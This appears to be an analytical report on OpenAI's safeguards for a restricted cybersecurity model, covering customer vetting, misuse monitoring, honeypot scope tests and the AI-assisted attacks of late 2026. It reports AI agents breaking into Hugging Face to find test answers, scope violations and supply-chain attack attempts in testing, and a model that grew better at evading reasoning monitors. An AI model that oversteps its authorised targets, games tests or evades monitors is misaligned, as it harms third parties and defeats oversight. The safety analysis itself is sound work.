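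OpenAI relies on an automated system called Private Safety Processing, which it previewed on 19 August, to check GPT-6 Cyber for misuse. The system links related interactions and looks for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards, coordination between accounts, or a series of innocent-looking requests that adds up to something harmful. When it finds one, it sends OpenAI a narrow signal that identifies the type of activity, but OpenAI's staff do not see the prompts or answers behind it.

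The system still needs some stored record of the past to recognise a pattern. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), either the customer can keep the data on infrastructure it controls, or OpenAI can store it in encrypted form while the customer holds the keys. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* noted that OpenAI was still developing the second option in August. It also noted that, despite the deletion guarantee, OpenAI may keep images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

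After an alert, the customer can investigate using its own records and can choose to share them with OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision. In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS that OpenAI holds the alert while the customer holds the case. Gogia thought the system was entirely feasible but that the hard part would be verifying what an alert meant.

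Verification is especially hard for GPT-6 Cyber. A series of requests that ends in a working exploit is a strong warning sign on a general model, but it may be routine on GPT-6 Cyber. A criminal and a penetration tester can make exactly the same requests, but only the tester has permission to attack the target. A signal about the type of activity cannot establish whether a user has that permission.

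The response to an alert also depends on who is misusing the model. If it is a rogue employee, the employer has strong reason to search its records and stop them. But if the approved organisation is the attacker, or an intruder controls its systems, OpenAI may have to act on the alert alone. It could suspend the account without seeing the prompts, but it would risk cutting off a legitimate team during an emergency.

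### Training the model to stay in scope

Vetting and monitoring mainly protect against people who would misuse GPT-6 Cyber. The model could also do harm while working for an honest researcher, by attacking a system the researcher had no permission to test. Security professionals call the list of permitted targets the "scope" of a security test, and an action against anything else is a scope violation. OpenAI's agents committed one in July, when they broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test.

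The problem recurred in later tests. Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests had recorded scope violations by Astra. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that many other programs depend on, so such a violation could harm people beyond the original target.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised, and tested this with ExploitGym Honeypot. A honeypot is a deliberately weak system that defenders set up to attract intruders. In the test, the model gets a difficult exploit-writing task surrounded by supporting services that are easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as a scope violation, even if it helps with the task. The setup resembles the situation that led to the July break-in.

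Riley reported the results:

| Model and conditions | Runs with a violation | Per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, without safety instructions | 5.51% | 551 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, without safety instructions | 0.07% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Cyber, with safety instructions | None observed | 0 |

The "safety instructions" are guidance that OpenAI or a customer gives the model when deploying it. Without them, GPT-6 Cyber strayed about one eightieth as often as its predecessor, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from the model itself.

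A security team may run a model thousands of times, so even a low violation rate matters. If each run had an independent 7-in-10,000 chance of a violation, a team would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation in a thousand runs. At GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate, it would reach that 50% chance after about a dozen runs.

A rare violation can easily fail to appear in a limited number of runs, so seeing none does not show that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% confidence upper limit of roughly 3/*n*. That limit would be about 30 per 10,000 after 1,000 runs without a violation, and about 3 per 10,000 after 10,000 such runs.

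Assuming ordinary rounding and at least one violation, the 0.07% rate implies that OpenAI graded at least 1,334 runs without the instructions, since one violation in fewer runs would round to 0.08% or more. If it graded only that many with the instructions, finding no violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.22%. That is three times the rate observed without the instructions, so the result would not show that they had helped. OpenAI would need about 4,300 runs with no violations to lower that limit to 0.07%.

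The comparison with GPT-5.6-Cyber is much more reliable. Even if the 0.07% came from one violation in 1,334 runs, the true violation rate would very probably be below 0.4%, compared with 5.51% for the older model.

OpenAI's honeypot figure of 59.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from different conditions and does not belong in the same comparison, though including it would make the progress look even more dramatic. OpenAI included a honeypot test based on difficult ExploitGym problems in Astra's system card in September, so the idea predates GPT-6 Cyber, but changing the instructions, tasks or bait could alter the rate a great deal.

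### Why the honeypot test does not predict real use

The test may exaggerate the danger in one respect, because OpenAI put easy but forbidden targets right beside a very hard task. Most real assignments will give a model less incentive to break the rules.

In other respects the test may understate the danger. OpenAI built it around a known failure and trained the new model to avoid that kind of failure. GPT-6 Cyber could have become very good at leaving nearby services alone while remaining less reliable when it has other opportunities to overstep its limits. It might also detect that such conveniently weak services are part of a test. The test also used separate runs, so it didn't cover the cooperation between agents seen in July.

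In real work, the limits of an authorised attack are also less clear. A company may authorise an attack on its website without mentioning that another firm runs the login page. Problems can arise even with written limits, as an exercise by the UK's AISI shows. OpenAI says AISI told agents to attack three connected simulated environments and named several systems that were out of scope. It also gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated networks. It identified 19 events of concern, of which two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another lab.

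AISI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity filters to measure its underlying ability, so the exercise does not show how often Sol would stray in a normal product. But a penetration tester may well give GPT-6 Cyber the same setup, with a target network, a list of exclusions and an internet connection.

The honeypot rates also don't measure how severe the remaining failures were. A run counts as a violation whether the model made one attempt on a forbidden service and stopped, or took over the service and used what it found there. Severity also depends on whether the model told the researcher what it had done and whether a monitor would have interrupted it. OpenAI could have described the violations in these terms without revealing any exploit, which would have given customers a much better idea of what a rate of 7 in 10,000 means for them.

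Scope training does not protect against a dishonest user. It teaches GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope its user sets, but a criminal can declare a bank's servers to be in scope. A model that follows its instructions perfectly would then attack those servers.

### What the framework requires and what OpenAI chose

The Preparedness Framework sets the general standard that safeguards must meet, and OpenAI picks the measures. The framework does not require approved networks, honeypot tests or Private Safety Processing.

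The restriction to vetted customers was therefore also OpenAI's choice, but the company had little alternative. It had trained GPT-6 Cyber to refuse less, so it could hardly rely on refusals as it had with Astra. Because OpenAI's case for release rests on trusted users, the company could not drop the vetting without finding another way to meet the requirement.

Scope training is likewise one possible safeguard against unauthorised actions. Even if the model took no such actions in the honeypot test, that would be a poor reason to remove other safeguards, such as isolation and monitoring.

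Many of these protections predate the Critical rating, since GPT-5.6-Cyber already came with identity checks, monitoring and a legal attestation. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI required another approval beyond Red membership, limited API requests to approved networks by default, and trained the model more thoroughly to stay in scope. Existing GPT-5.6-Cyber customers would notice the extra approval and the network rule, but the framework's own requirements grew mainly for development, which customers don't see.

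### Stolen accounts, self-assessment and excluded defenders

OpenAI tries to make stolen credentials harder to use, because an attacker who logs in as an approved user bypasses the vetting. TokenFeed reported that, from 1 June, users on the highest access tier of the time had to adopt phishing-resistant authentication, which prevents a fake website from capturing and reusing their login. Single sign-on lets an employer cut off a departing employee at once, and the network rule stops many outsiders who have obtained a key.

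These measures work well against a thief who has only a password or a key. They do much less against an intruder who controls an employee's computer inside an approved network, because the requests then come from the expected machine and location. OpenAI would have to notice a change in behaviour, which is hard when a penetration tester's normal work already looks alarming. Every new Red customer adds more computers that an intruder could take over, so the planned expansion of access increases the risk even if every customer is honest.

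As with Astra, OpenAI judges its own precautions. It selects the customers, writes the rules for exceptions and designed the honeypot test. OpenAI can reply that it publishes a system card and discloses results that can hurt its reputation, including an embarrassing honeypot rate for a model it had sold since August. It also brings in outside laboratories such as Irregular. But Irregular's comparison of Astra and GPT-6 Cyber covered their capabilities, not their safeguards. To assess the safeguards, an outsider would need to try to get through the vetting, misuse an approved account or trigger the alerts. A good result from such a test would be more reassuring than another capability score.

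Defenders outside the programme complain instead that the safeguards are too strict. In August, many faced high refusal rates from leading AI models, according to Axios. The Stack called the customers with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber an "inner circle". Large security companies can manage the paperwork, run single sign-on and assign someone to administer the account. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may be unable to do any of this, even though a flaw in that software could expose thousands of companies.

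Cost is another obstacle. TrustList gives GPT-6 Cyber's standard price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). At those rates, an investigation that used ten million input tokens and one million output tokens would cost $300. That would be a negligible expense for a bank but a significant one for an unpaid maintainer, especially as most investigations find nothing.

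OpenAI has responded by offering cheaper access. *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidies, but does not guarantee money, eligibility or a particular model. In November, OpenAI also opened early access to Astra through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers. Blue will be enough for many of them, since software maintainers mostly need to find and fix flaws. It is less useful to maintainers who have to prove that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will treat it as urgent, because that can require work that Astra with Blue still mostly refuses.

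## Rival models and AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber can hold attackers back only while they have no comparable model. By the autumn of 2026, other companies had strong security models, and attackers were already using AI to break into networks. The value of the restrictions therefore depends partly on what OpenAI's rivals allow and which models attackers use.

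### Restricted access at Google and Anthropic

In July, Google DeepMind announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding, confirming and patching vulnerabilities. The company planned to limit access to governments and trusted partners because attackers could also use the technology (Paganini, 2026, *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*).

Google followed this in September with the Fairwind Program. Under the programme, described in Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, a selected group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners can use advanced Gemini models to find and fix flaws. Google argued that defenders had faced a poor choice until then. The largest models were expensive and hard to control across a company's code, while smaller open-weight models struggled with complicated repairs. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes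 the trained model itself, so anyone can run it privately and strip out its safeguards.)

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes the company's automatic blocking of security work for professionals who qualify. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers, starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic calls Opus 5.5 its most capable cyber model yet. People outside the programme can still use the company's generally available models, but with more blocking. OpenAI takes much the same approach with Astra.

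OpenAI's Critical rating concerns what a model can do with its refusals largely removed, while Anthropic's categories apply to what a user asks for and Google's limits to who the customer is. A restriction on a Google or Anthropic model therefore does not necessarily make it equivalent to a Critical one. Before the October change, the software security company Cycode described two of Anthropic's categories. One covers prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which Anthropic blocks even for approved customers. The other covers high-risk work with a clear defensive purpose, which approved customers may do.

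Restricted access is therefore a poor guide to capability. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was rated High, but released Astra to everyone although it was rated Critical. A rival's formal capability threshold would not translate directly into OpenAI's either, since each company writes its own definitions and judges its own results.

Shared tests are more useful for comparing companies. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in April that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute has since built harder simulations, including Zero Energy, which Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved. It expects to test other companies' leading models. Until it publishes those results, Zero Energy can't be used to tell whether Google or Anthropic has a model as capable as Astra.

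### The attacks reported in autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents through the steps of a break-in. Developers originally built these frameworks for authorised security testing. Artex was the framework attracting the most attention.

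The NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because anyone could combine these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell access to commercial models without permission. The frameworks work quickly, search exhaustively and run without breaks, but the NCSC found that they exploit familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier.

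The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) gave a similar account on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). It reported that attackers had run AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The attackers typically exploit a series of minor configuration mistakes until they control a system. The FBI uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because of a presidential order, as Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, so the phrase does not mean that the attackers had unusually advanced models.

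People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). The FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, Skinner reported. There is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks have increased, but the size of the increase is unclear.

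Neither the NCSC nor the FBI has linked these attacks to a model rated Critical. The FBI's technical description identifies Artex, but not the AI models that attackers ran with it. GPT-6 Cyber cannot have started the trend, because the FBI dates malicious use of Artex back to at least August and OpenAI released the model in November.

Astra is harder to rule out on timing alone. OpenAI released it to the public on 3 September, about when the NCSC began to see the rise, and an illegal reseller could in principle sell access to it. But the attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, which does not resemble the capability that made Astra Critical. The first Critical condition requires working zero-day exploits for hardened systems.

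Investigators might also fail to recognise that an attack involved a Critical model. The security company Sophos warned in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that AI assistance often leaves no visible trace in an attack's records. In one unusual case, Sophos could establish that attackers had used AI because they had left their development framework on a device it could examine. Identifying the particular model would often be even harder.

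### Whether restrictions give defenders a useful head start

The main argument for restricting GPT-6 Cyber is that defenders can repair flaws before attackers have a tool that finds them. The developer Andrew O'Shei made this argument the day after the launch. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026) describes restriction as a practical way to give large companies and software vendors a head start on checking their systems.

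A head start helps only if users install the fixes before attackers get a comparable model.

Software makers have been fixing large numbers of vulnerabilities. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said on 3 November that major technology companies were repairing hundreds in a single update. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October. Mozilla began fixing the Firefox flaws soon after OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

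This is encouraging but incomplete evidence for the head-start argument. A monthly total does not show how long each flaw stayed open after discovery. The October total also predates GPT-6 Cyber's release, and it is unclear how many of the flaws OpenAI had reported. Exploitation did not rise to match, which could mean that defenders were ahead or that attackers had not yet caught up with the new tools.

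Installing the fixes may be the hardest step. Sophos described two flaws from 2026. Attackers exploited one, in the security product Ivanti Sentry, within 24 hours of a proof of concept being published, and the other, in LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models, within 36 hours. An organisation that installs updates once a month could have been exposed for weeks.

In the LiteLLM case, the attackers targeted databases that held customers' keys for AI services. A stolen key can let an attacker use a commercial model under someone else's account. OpenAI's approved-network rule for GPT-6 Cyber is meant to make stolen keys less useful.

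The NCSC had already told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws, The Record reported. After the Zero Energy result on 1 December, the agency advised them to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many organisations will struggle to do this. A hospital, for example, may be unable to restart important machines whenever an update arrives.

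The other unknown is how long the head start will last. Lawfare pointed to Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In an independent evaluation, Kimi performed competitively with both on structured cybersecurity tasks but was worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Those skills matter most for a Critical rating, so the leading companies' advantage was probably longer than the gaps between release dates.

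By July, open-weight models were approaching the cyber capabilities of the leading American models, researchers told Axios (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). The UK institute has also warned that such models could soon match Anthropic's Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. The warning suggests that defenders should plan for a head start of months rather than many years, but it does not mean that attackers will soon have an equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber, which is two models ahead of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

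### What the restrictions cost defenders

Critics of restricted access argue that it burdens honest users most, because attackers can ignore the rules and pick another model. Axios reported that underground markets already sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that sophisticated attackers may avoid Anthropic's models to escape the company's monitoring. Restrictions can also block defenders, as in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face respond to the break-in.

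O'Shei thinks the restrictions shift risk onto independent software maintainers, who may receive a flood of AI-generated reports without an equally capable model to help them respond.

The spread of Artex shows that restricting a tool can achieve little once people have copies of it. GitHub, the main site for sharing software, no longer hosted Artex after 8 October. ThreatRoundup reported a count of 8,427 exposed Artex control panels between June and late November, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after 8 October. Some belonged to researchers and authorised testers, so the count does not measure criminal use. GPT-6 Cyber differs from Artex because it runs on OpenAI's servers and the company can cut off a customer.

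The burden on defenders alone does not justify opening GPT-6 Cyber to everyone, because wider access might help attackers more. Martin reported that David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to favour attackers, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The agency argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers do. For example, an attacker loses little when an agent's attempt fails, but a defender's agent could shut down a hospital's network with a bad repair.

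Criminals succeeded in the autumn attacks without a Critical model, but they might still gain from having one. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a simulated network, in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The simulation had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a real attack could be harder. But at close to that price, a criminal group could afford to attack many networks.

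Restricting one model therefore does little to stop attacks that rely on exposed keys and poor configuration. It could do much more against attacks that need new exploits for hardened systems, as long as few other models can produce them. Google and Anthropic's limits on access also help, because an attacker whom OpenAI turns away cannot simply get unrestricted help from another leading American company. If either company dropped its safeguards, the framework's clause on rivals' models could apply.

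Companies can reduce the burden on defenders without removing the restrictions. In August, Anthropic widened defenders' access to its Mythos 5 model and created a $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak credits serve a similar purpose. But credits pay for computing, and a volunteer with hundreds of reports to check may lack time more than money.

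### OpenAI after the November release

On 13 November, Bot Mutiny still described extending GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers as a plan. OpenAI does not appear to have announced by 5 December that the extension was complete.

OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol its top cybersecurity rating, Critical, according to passages from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The card, dated 17 November, describes them as OpenAI's most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks. If that comparison includes the restricted GPT-6 Cyber, that model held the lead for only twelve days.

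OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to the new models, but its tests showed that their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, so the company adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz judged that this only partly fixed the problem. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than the original Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitors to lose most of their value in the cases that matter, though for now they can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions.

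OpenAI also announced in November that outside assessors would work inside the company. There is no public sign so far that they will examine its cyber safeguards. A review of those safeguards could test whether an impostor can pass the Daybreak vetting and whether OpenAI would notice an approved customer misusing GPT-6 Cyber.
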